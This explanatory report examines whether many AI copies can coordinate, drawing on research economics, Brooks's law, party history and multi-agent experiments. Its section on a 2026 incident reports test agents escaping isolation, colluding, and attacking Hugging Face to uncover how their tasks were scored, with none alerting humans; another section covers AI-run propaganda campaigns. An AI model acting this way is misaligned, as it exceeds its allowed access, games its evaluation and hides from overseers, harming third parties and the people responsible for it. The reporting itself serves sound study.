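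where A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that progress becomes harder more quickly as technology advances. As before, λ measures how much is lost by having many researchers work at once.

When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the loss from harder ideas must exactly cancel the gain from extra effort. This happens when

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

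Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort therefore gives λ/β, but not λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring the return to AI research from two growth rates in the same way, which would also leave λ unknown.

The first two rows of the table show the pairs of values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives for the American economy. The third row is a made-up example with the same λ/β as the first.

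| λ | β | Growth in technology when effort grows 4% a year | Immediate gain from 10 times the effort | Immediate gain from 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.29% a year | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.25% a year | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.29% a year | 3.2 times | 32 times |

All three rows imply almost the same past growth but very different results from a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers. A developer therefore cannot use the history of steady growth to determine which row is correct.

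To estimate λ separately, economists need cases in which research effort grew at different rates. They compare years, firms or countries and find the values of λ and β that best fit the differences. According to Erdil and colleagues, this takes measurements of technology at four or more dates, and more if the data are noisy. Even then, they often find that no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Hardly anyone believes that research is useless, so the data are probably too poor to reveal its effect.

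One difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. To study progress in computer chess, an economist could count only the people writing the best chess programs or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a new field, the smaller group may grow much faster because it starts from almost nobody. Patent counts can also mislead, because a change in patent law can alter them without any change in the amount of research.

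Published estimates of the exponent therefore vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists exponents of 0.12 to 0.3 from one study of American patents, 0.10 to 0.48 from a study of the United States and Germany, and 0.30 to 0.85 from one model of richer countries. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns, with an average exponent of around 0.2. The economist Michael Kremer has considered a value above 1, because researchers may learn from one another.

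An exponent of 0.2 would mean that 10,000 scientists achieved only about six times as much as one, which is hard to believe. Errors in measuring research effort tend to push the estimate down, and statistical methods designed to reduce such errors give higher values. These studies also compare changes in the size of existing research forces, perhaps by a few per cent or a few times, so the same exponent may not hold from one scientist to 10,000.

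A λ between 0.5 and 0.75 is a reasonable assumption for a growing field, but the evidence is too weak to confirm that λ is the same for agents and human teams. Most of these estimates also describe whole industries or countries, where rival laboratories hide their results and unknowingly repeat one another's work. A single developer could let all its copies see the same results.

### Why newcomers can slow a project down

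Fred Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers don't know the project, so experienced colleagues have to stop work to teach them. Someone also has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to keep informed.

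Suppose ten programmers have four weeks of work left when their manager adds five more. For the first four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team therefore does the work of only 7.5 people in those weeks and finishes almost five days late. If ten weeks of work had remained, the team would have finished about nine days early. In this example, adding the newcomers saves time only if more than six weeks of work remain.

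Five copies that started with an experienced copy's memory of the project could be useful on their first day if the manager had five separate tasks for them.

Communication becomes a bigger problem as a group grows. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for 1,000. If every pair talked for ten minutes a week, each member of the group of ten would spend an hour and a half talking, and each member of the larger group would spend 166.5 of the week's 168 hours.

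Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. They could divide the 1,000 people into 100 teams of ten, put the team leaders into groups of ten, and choose a leader from each of those groups to meet the others. This leaves 4,995 pairs, exactly 1% of the original. But a chemist may never hear that someone three teams away has already solved her problem. Copies can read and write faster than people can talk, but a million of them would have about 500 billion pairs, so they would need some structure too.

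### Where small groups stop improving

Early psychology experiments suggest that a second person often helps more than a third or fourth. AI Impacts describes a 1952 study in which Taylor and Faust gave people problems like the game of twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better overall than pairs. Groups also took less time per problem than individuals, but used more working time when added up across members.

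The results varied with the task. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups beat individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Anyone in a group can solve a clue and tell the others, but the words of a new crossword have to fit together, so one person's change may spoil another's work. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups learning a maze got through it faster and with fewer false moves than individuals.

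Averaging estimates is a task that does benefit from larger groups. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, people estimated the weights of objects. The averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. If n people make independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is

typical error of the average = individual error / √n

so 100 people have a tenth of one person's error. The formula no longer works if they share a mistake. If half the variation in their errors is common to everyone, even an infinite number of people cannot reduce the error below about 71% of one person's.

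In 2010, Woolley and colleagues found that a group's performance across different tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on the intelligence of the average or cleverest member. Copying the best engineer might therefore produce a mediocre team. In 2015, McHaney and colleagues found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups, which supports Patel's proposal to copy established teams.

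These were small groups working on short tasks, often with answers the experimenters already knew. Scientists work together for years on problems whose answers nobody knows, so their publications are a better guide to research.

### Do large teams make different discoveries?

In a 2017 preprint, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. They published a larger version in *Nature* in 2019, which covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They wanted to know whether a piece of work replaced earlier ideas or built on them, and used later citations to find out:

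disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the work it cites. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the earlier work. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4. If every later paper cited both, the score would be −1.

As teams grew from one to fifty members, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. Large teams also tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams used older and less familiar ideas. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter, nearly two-thirds of the effect on disruption remained, so differences between the people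 who choose small and large teams can't explain all of it.

Huang and Xie challenged this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026). Large teams cite more earlier work, and a paper with more references is more likely to be cited alongside one of them. This lowers its disruption score even if the paper is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size instead of falling.

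Huang and Xie also proposed a score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The score rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. They note that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), showing that the new score strongly favours famous papers. A reference can count against a paper's disruption only if more than half the authors who cite the paper also cite that reference. If a paper has 5,000 citations, any reference cited fewer than 2,500 times must count in its favour. The original measure gives 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers negative scores, meaning that they mainly developed existing ideas. The new one gives 106 of those 107 a positive score.

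One of the prize-winning papers reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms soon after another team had created one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original measure and +0.61 on the new one. Because it extended a recent discovery, it is hard to see as mainly disruptive.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million articles, and found that papers by several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. Lin and colleagues' criticism of the new score is convincing, but it does not explain the reversal that Huang and Xie obtained with the original measure. Large teams might also be more likely to produce both papers that strongly develop earlier work and papers that strongly disrupt it, so the dispute remains open.

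Neither group measured how much research a team did per person. In the preprint, ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper. That would be a small gain if all ten worked on it as long as a solo author would, but authors often work on several papers at once. The study therefore gives no value for λ.

A developer could run 999 copies of an AI as one large team, or as 333 teams of three that each follow a different idea. With the small teams, it could then give the best result to a larger group to develop. Wu and colleagues describe human science as working somewhat like this, with large teams taking up ideas that succeeded in small ones.

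### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project grew about as fast as any human research organisation has. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and by June 1944 the project employed about 129,000 people, of whom about 84,500 were building its plants and 40,500 were operating them. A year later, with much of the construction finished, it employed about 100,000. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on it at some point, or almost four for every job that existed at its peak. Its managers therefore had to recruit and train many people to replace those who left, as well as to fill new jobs.

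Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was much smaller. Its community, including families, had about 3,500 people at the end of 1943 and 5,700 a year later. Scientists there worked on the design while engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built plants to separate the form of uranium that a bomb needed. Other engineers built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium.

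Groves did not know which method of separating uranium would work, so he paid for three at once. The apparent duplication reduced the risk that a single failure would ruin the project. The methods also turned out to work best together, and in 1945 the plants passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

Researchers could not solve some problems until they had the right materials. Los Alamos first planned a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a shell in a gun. In 1943, the chemist Glenn Seaborg warned that plutonium from a reactor might contain an isotope that would set off the reaction too early. Physicists could not check this with the tiny samples they had, which were made in particle accelerators and contained too little of the isotope. In spring 1944, they tested the first samples from a reactor at Oak Ridge and confirmed the problem. Los Alamos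 abandoned the gun design for plutonium that July and reorganised to work on a much harder one, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

A thousand more physicists might have prepared better for this result, but they could not have measured plutonium that did not yet exist. More workers could not have sped up the nuclear reactions at Hanford either. Uranium had to spend weeks in a reactor and then weeks cooling before chemists could extract its plutonium. The first large reactor started in September 1944, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. The first bomb test was in July.

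Calculations could also take a long time, even when many people shared them. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls managing a group that used punched-card machines to calculate how a bomb would behave. The group completed three problems in nine months, then nine in the next three months. When a colleague concluded from this that the group could solve one urgent problem in two or three weeks, Feynman explained that each problem still took much longer, because the group had been working on several at once. They eventually sped up the urgent problem by correcting mistakes on a few cards while the rest of the calculation continued.

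### Which obstacles copying removes

With AI copies, Groves would have needed far fewer recruiters and teachers for his scientific staff, though he would still have needed people or robots to build the plants. In general, copying helps more with the obstacles that slow an organisation's growth than with those that limit what a large organisation can achieve.

Estimates of λ from human researchers are therefore only a rough guide to the effect of adding copies. Hiring can lower the average ability of a staff, which copying does not, but it also brings in new skills and experience. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors are getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams are growing. He attributes both trends to how much more each person must learn. A team can combine what several specialists know, but an extra copy of a model adds no new knowledge unless it has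 learned something the others have not.

| Obstacle to growth | Effect of copying | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Removes it while spare hardware lasts | The operator starts another copy instead of looking for a suitable person. |
| Training | Removes most of it | A new copy has the model's existing skills and can start with another copy's memory. Teaching the model new skills still takes time and money. |
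| Turnover | Removes most of it | Copies do not resign, and the operator can save what they have learned. A new model may have to work from its predecessor's notes. |
| Communication | Reduces it | Copies exchange information quickly, but the number of possible pairs grows as fast as it does among people. |
| Division of work | Mostly leaves it | Someone must still find tasks that copies can do separately and then combine the results. |
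| Duplicated effort | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Similar copies are likely to try the same approach, although shared records can help them avoid repeating finished work. |
| Waiting for results | Leaves it | More copies cannot shorten a chemical reaction or make a patient respond to a drug sooner. |

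## What parties show about numbers and loyalty

A political party, unlike a research organisation, can use very large numbers of people who all do much the same thing, because every extra vote helps it. But it gains from them only while they stay loyal.

### How members give a party power

Members contribute less to a party through their own votes than by helping it win other people's. Britain's Labour Party had about 564,000 members at the end of 2017, and 12.9 million people voted for it that year. Even if every member voted Labour, they supplied only about 4% of its votes.

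Party members contribute money and knock on doors. Half a million members who each pay £30 a year bring in £15 million. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that canvassers' visits raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among the people they reached, while phone calls made no measurable difference.

Canvassing divides easily among many people, but only up to a point. Suppose a constituency has 40,000 homes and a canvasser can visit 15 an hour. Visiting every home once would take about 2,700 hours, or 27 hours each for 100 volunteers. A thousand volunteers could do it in an afternoon. After that, more volunteers could only call on the same people again.

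Parties also draw their candidates from their members. A party that contests every seat in the House of Commons needs 650 candidates, and thousands more for local councils. Members also know things that staff at headquarters don't, such as which street has just lost its bus service and whom the neighbours blame.

### What growth costs a party

The British Labour Party's membership nearly tripled in two years, from about 194,000 at the end of 2014 to 388,000 a year later and 544,000 a year after that. Many joined to support Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing MP who won the leadership in September 2015 although few of his parliamentary colleagues wanted him as leader. Labour MPs voted no confidence in him by 172 to 40 the following June, but members and supporters re-elected him three months later.

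The newcomers changed Labour's direction as well as its size, but they did not reliably bring it votes. Its share of the vote rose from 30% in 2015 to 40% in 2017, then fell to 32% in 2019, when it still had more than half a million members.

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, thought that a party's growth usually shifted power from its members to its leaders. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied the German Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy to which he had once belonged. It grew from 384,000 members in 1906 to almost 1.1 million in 1914. Fifty people can debate every decision in one room, but 10,000 could not, because no speaker of that time could make himself heard by so many. A large party therefore has to elect delegates and hire full-time officials.

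Party officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's newspapers, money and agenda. Most members are busy and glad to leave the work to someone else. In time, the officials come to depend on their posts and protect the organisation even at the expense of its aims. Michels concluded, "Who says organisation, says oligarchy." He called this an iron law, which is too strong, because in the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues studied an American printers' union in which two internal parties competed and regularly replaced the leadership.

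Copying would remove only some of the causes of oligarchy that Michels described. A copy has no salary to protect, and it can read far more messages than an official can. But a million copies could not all take part in every decision. Whoever controls their hardware and instructions would also start with much more power over them than any party official has over members.

The economist Mancur Olson asked why anyone helps a large group at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a self-interested person has little reason to pay for something she will enjoy whether or not she contributes. In a simple version of his argument, she joins only if

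p × B + s > c

where p is how much her help raises the chance of success, B is what success is worth to her, s is any private reward for joining, and c is the cost. Suppose a party's victory would be worth £1,000 to her and her help raises its chances by one in a million. Her expected gain is a tenth of a penny, so she will not pay a £30 subscription unless the party offers her something else. Olson noted that the party machines of American cities gave their active workers jobs and favours.

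Millions of people nevertheless join parties without any material reward. They may enjoy campaigning or consider it a duty. Olson's theory can explain their membership if these feelings count as private rewards, but it then predicts much less about who will join.

An operator would not have to promise a copy a job to make it campaign. However, if training has rewarded each copy for succeeding at its own task, a copy may put that task before the group's, just as a party worker may put getting a job before the party's goals.

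Even members who work hard may disagree about what the party is for. In December 1920, the French Socialist Party had about 180,000 members. At a congress in Tours, its delegates voted by about three to one to join the Communist International, which Lenin's Bolsheviks had founded the year before. The majority became the French Communist Party, with about 110,000 members in 1921, and the minority rebuilt the Socialist Party with about 50,000. Roughly 20,000 people belonged to neither. The Communists took the main newspaper, but 55 of the party's 68 deputies in parliament stayed with the Socialists.

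### What copies could do for a party

The deputies at Tours kept their seats because a seat legally belongs to the person elected, whatever happens to the party. AI copies have no such legal standing, which limits how much of a party's work they could take over.

| Source of power | What copies could do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Persuade voters and remind them to vote | Casting a ballot |
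| Money | Earn money and write appeals for donations | Giving it, where the law restricts who may donate |
| Canvassing | Write to voters, phone them and answer their questions | Visiting them at home |
| Candidates | Research policy, draft speeches and advise | Standing for election and holding office |
| Local knowledge | Study surveys, council records and letters from residents | Noticing what nobody has written down |

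Someone who ran a million copies of an AI would still have one vote. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott offered voters in Brighton an AI system, "AI Steve", that would help decide how he voted in parliament. Endacott was the legal candidate, and he received 179 votes.

Copies would be most useful in persuasion, where a party could reach every voter individually and at once. They could also make a party look bigger than it is. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes research at the University of Southern California in which AI agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. Ballon imagines a wave of posts two weeks before a vote that looks like a grassroots movement but has no people behind it.

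A party's strength is relative to its rivals', though. If two parties each send ten million personal messages, neither may gain anything, although either would lose by stopping alone. Voters also have limited attention, so someone might read one thoughtful letter about her local hospital but would probably ignore the fiftieth.

### Superorganisms and clans

A party of copies might at least avoid quarrels like Labour's and splits like the one at Tours. Patel claims that copying would end the agency problem inside a firm, and the same reasoning would apply to a party whose workers had no careers or factions of their own. In his paper on emulations of human brains, Shulman describes in more detail how an operator could keep copies loyal.

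The operator would first test a copy thoroughly by watching it in staged situations and inspecting its software. The operator would then save the copy at a point when its motives were known, and run as many duplicates as needed. After each duplicate had worked for a short time, the operator would delete it, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh one from the saved state.

Most people would resist this treatment, so Shulman's superorganisms consist of emulations that accept it. Some might regard a copy made the night before as a continuation of themselves, so that deletion would cost them only a day's memories. Others might be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are. Shulman expects competition to favour both attitudes. If emulations can be copied freely, their wages should fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware, and then even a modest advantage in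 productivity would let one group outbid the rest. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), presented at a seminar in Oxford in January 2010, applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

Loyalty of this kind would be politically dangerous. Shulman points out that one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. A dictator with human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd, but if one copy would obey, the others probably would too.

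The economist Robin Hanson expects looser groups of copies. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), most brain emulations are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. The copies of each person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Clan members still have their own jobs and interests, and the clans trade and compete with one another.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson gives several reasons to doubt that copies would form much larger or more tightly knit groups. Teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, but nations achieve much less. The pattern is similar in evolution, where the values in one organism's brain fit together better than those of a large family or a species. Minds with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. Property rights and contracts already let people with different values cooperate, so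 a group might gain little from also securing complete loyalty. A copy could even agree to the terms of its life before the operator created it.

His strongest objection is that copies doing different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who keeps restarting a single version has to choose the one that is best on average, which may be worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's operator could save a version that had learned a job, but that version would also contain any change in its values that the learning had caused.

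Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained emulation would share values more easily and so coordinate a little better. Both men were writing about emulated humans, who would have human self-interest. Today's models are made differently, so neither argument settles how their copies would behave.

### How identical copies come to differ

A copy's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. Suppose a party assigns one copy to a fishing port and another to a large city. After a month, the first has read thousands of complaints about catch limits and the second has read as many about food prices. If the party then asks both to draft a fishing policy, they may disagree, although their weights are still identical. The party could wipe both memories, but it would then lose the local knowledge it had wanted them to gain.

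Instructions can divide copies even faster. Rival parties could rent the same commercial model and tell their copies to defeat each other. The opposing copies would have the same weights but, if they followed their instructions, no loyalty to one another.

Agents also divide up work without being told to. In *Project Sid* (2024), agents in simulated societies inside the video game Minecraft developed specialised roles, and they changed their collective rules as well as following them. Specialisation is useful, since a party needs a treasurer as well as canvassers, but it was also how Michels's officials began to drift away from their members.

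### Agreement without a leader

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether copies of a model would stay united through a series of decisions without a leader. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others, and asked it to choose again. Each agent had about ten turns on average. If the group then agreed, it stayed together. Otherwise it split into two, as a divided party might, and each part repeated the process. A group of 150 agents using the model Llama 3 70B kept splitting until it had formed smaller, stable groups, including one of 25.

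For almost every model, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first option:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, tanh is a standard S-shaped function, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it chooses the first option about 60% of the time, which matches that option's current share, so the majority does not grow. If β is 3, it chooses the first option about 77% of the time, and the majority keeps growing.

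Agreement therefore becomes possible only when β is above 1. In practice it has to be higher still, at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely:

- about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B
- about 80 for GPT-4o
- about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo
- at least 1,000, the largest group tested, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

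Informal human groups usually reach 150 to 300 people, though researchers dispute that range. More capable AI models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The highest figures are the least certain, and De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

The limit may have little to do with the agents' ability to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to the difficulty of judging the size of a majority from a long list of names and choices. If so, an operator might remove the limit by giving each agent a tally, such as 612 others for one option and 387 for the other. But De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found no major loss of accuracy when they asked models only to count, and concluded that the social setting mattered. The two explanations have yet to be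 reconciled.

Parties have to make some nearly arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good candidates to support. But this experiment had no right answer, and the agents had no memory, no private information and nothing to gain or lose. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that it shows "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

An agent that follows the majority will stay with a group only as long as most of the others do, so its conformity doesn't show loyalty. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, groups of agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. De Marzo says that in later work, groups of agents that behaved well individually settled into bad collective states through conformity alone, and that reversing whatever had caused the change did not undo it. A party of copies that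 conform this way might rarely split, but a mistake that most of them adopted could become very hard to correct.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing united around an aim it had not given them. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a series of computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined records of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

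About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared an interest in finding a way to pass anyway. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how OpenAI scored the test.

Most of the 500 agents that did not join were not objecting to the attack. Of the 533 agents using the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused outright because it considered the attack malicious. Another avoided actions that might have damaged Hugging Face's systems but otherwise carried on. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human.

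Agents freely shared discoveries that no longer helped them, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Olson would have expected them to take what they needed from the board and contribute nothing. However, the agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Organisers recruited agents that had almost used up their computing budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a very large budget left was more reluctant, but the others pressed it until it concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment decided not to run its own version, because doing so might have made it fail its task.

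Most of the recruits also seem to have joined out of self-interest. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified 97 that wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 that mentioned helping the others. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

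Leaders emerged within a day, without an election. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier copy with the same task, and had far more computing budget left. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also invented rules that let one of them pause or veto another's plans, but the rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, heard none, and went ahead.

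The incident is the best evidence so far that hundreds of copies can pursue a common aim for days, but it does not show that identical weights were the reason. Copies of a second model also joined in, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. Nobody compared the agents with a group of unrelated models. The agents also had little reason to compete, because one agent's success did not prevent another's. Members of a party compete for a limited number of seats, and nobody knows whether these agents would have helped each other as much if only ten of them could pass.

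Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Agents can also stay united and achieve very little. In autumn 2026, Y Combinator Labs, the research arm of a start-up investor, and a company called Olam Labs placed 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a Minecraft world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents could send messages, share files and consult a directory of the group.

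According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, 46 of the agents sent their first message to Ada, the agent listed first in the directory. Ada became the leader for that reason alone and received 616 direct messages, about one every 18 seconds. The copies' similarity probably contributed, since agents that reason alike are likely to pick the same name from a list.

The colony began by felling almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Then night fell, and monsters killed agents 22 times in the first 20 minutes. Agents lost only their equipment when they died, but they became extremely cautious. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that Ada eventually told them to stop exploring far away and wait in lit shelters for safe tasks, which protected them but left them short of food. They responded with more administration. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed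 in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser and one block of wheat.

No faction formed and nobody seized power. The agents exchanged about 5,900 messages, roughly one per agent every minute and a half, but never built a thriving civilisation. Michels feared that officials would put the organisation before its purpose because they depended on their posts. These agents did something similar, even though they had no salaries or careers to protect.

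The researchers recognised the same habits in agents that write software, but they ran this trial only once, with one model. They also did not test five agents or 50 people for the same three hours, so the colony's failure may have come from its size, the model or the game.

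## Controlled tests of larger agent teams

A controlled test, unlike the Minecraft trial, keeps the task and model the same and changes only the number of agents or how they work together.

The result depends heavily on what the team is compared with. Researchers can compare a team of five with a single agent given the same total computation, or with the best result from five agents that are not allowed to communicate, which they call "best of five". If the team does no better than the best of five, its members gained nothing from communicating.

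### Which tasks agents can share

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had each one work alone and in four kinds of team:

- independent, where agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them
- centralised, where a lead agent divides the work and checks the results
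- decentralised, where agents debate until they agree
- hybrid, where agents have a leader but can also talk to one another

Each team had the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds as a lone agent, so each team member got fewer. The table shows how much the teams' average scores rose or fell relative to the lone agent's.

| Tasks | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
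| Finding information on the web | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. Lone agents scored 35% on average, because they searched news reports and company filings one after another and did not cover enough material. Centralised teams searched several sources at the same time and scored 63%.

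The Minecraft tasks cannot be usefully split among agents. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents. The recipe and inventory agents contributed nothing, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, but their messages used up the team's budget. Lone agents scored 57% and independent teams scored 17%.

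Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a lone agent once the lone agent scored above about 45%. A team then has less room to improve on the lone agent's score, but coordinating takes just as much work. This result does not establish 45% as a general threshold.

Decentralised teams still gained slightly on office work, where lone agents scored 63%. The estimate used only six sets of tasks, and the Minecraft tasks had both a high starting score and steps that had to happen in order, so either could explain the loss. Relative gains can also be larger when the starting score is low, since a team can improve on a score of 35% by at most 187%, but on a score of 63% by at most 59%.

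Nobody voted on the independent teams' answers or picked the best one, so a single bad answer could spoil the combined result. Their poor results therefore do not show that separate attempts are useless. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' records that errors multiplied about 17-fold in independent teams and about fourfold in centralised ones, where the leader checked the work. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of lone agents.

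Anthropic considers simple agent collectives useful today for problems that split into independent parts but still let agents specialise or learn from one another. Its example is searching software for security flaws, where each agent can take a different file. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's comparisons, in which agents that coordinated found more flaws than agents working separately, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so coordination may have helped mainly by spreading the agents out.

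### Where adding agents stops helping

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of a model, keeping everything else as simple as possible. The copies took turns discussing a question, each reading everything the others had written before contributing. After three rounds, the first copy wrote the final answer.

Teams of small models, with seven or eight billion weights, did not reliably beat a single copy. Teams of models with about 70 billion weights scored higher as they grew, up to a certain size, and then got worse. The decline was steepest in logical reasoning, where accuracy with Llama 3.1 fell by about 27 percentage points as the team grew from one agent to eight.

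The cost of such a discussion grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If n agents speak in each of three rounds, they make 3n contributions, and each speaker reads all the earlier ones. The total number of contributions read is

3n(3n − 1)/2

which is 15 for two agents and 276 for eight. Four times as many agents therefore do about 18 times as much reading.

Longer discussions might confuse a model simply because they are long. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that teams of every size read the same amount of text. With Qwen2.5, accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. However, they asked only 17 questions in each subject, three times each, so the decline from four agents to eight was from 37 correct answers out of 51 to 33.

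Both models date from 2024, before developers trained models to work in teams. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on agent collectives at OpenAI, told Patel that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. The decline beyond four agents may therefore reflect a lack of training in teamwork as much as a permanent limit.

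The structure of the discussion also matters. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues in which agents shared information only with certain others, rather than with the whole group. As the group grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off.

A developer that pays by the token may want to stop adding agents before the results get worse. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Beyond that, doubling the team more than doubled total token use. This part of the study measured only cost, so the team of eight did not necessarily build the best software.

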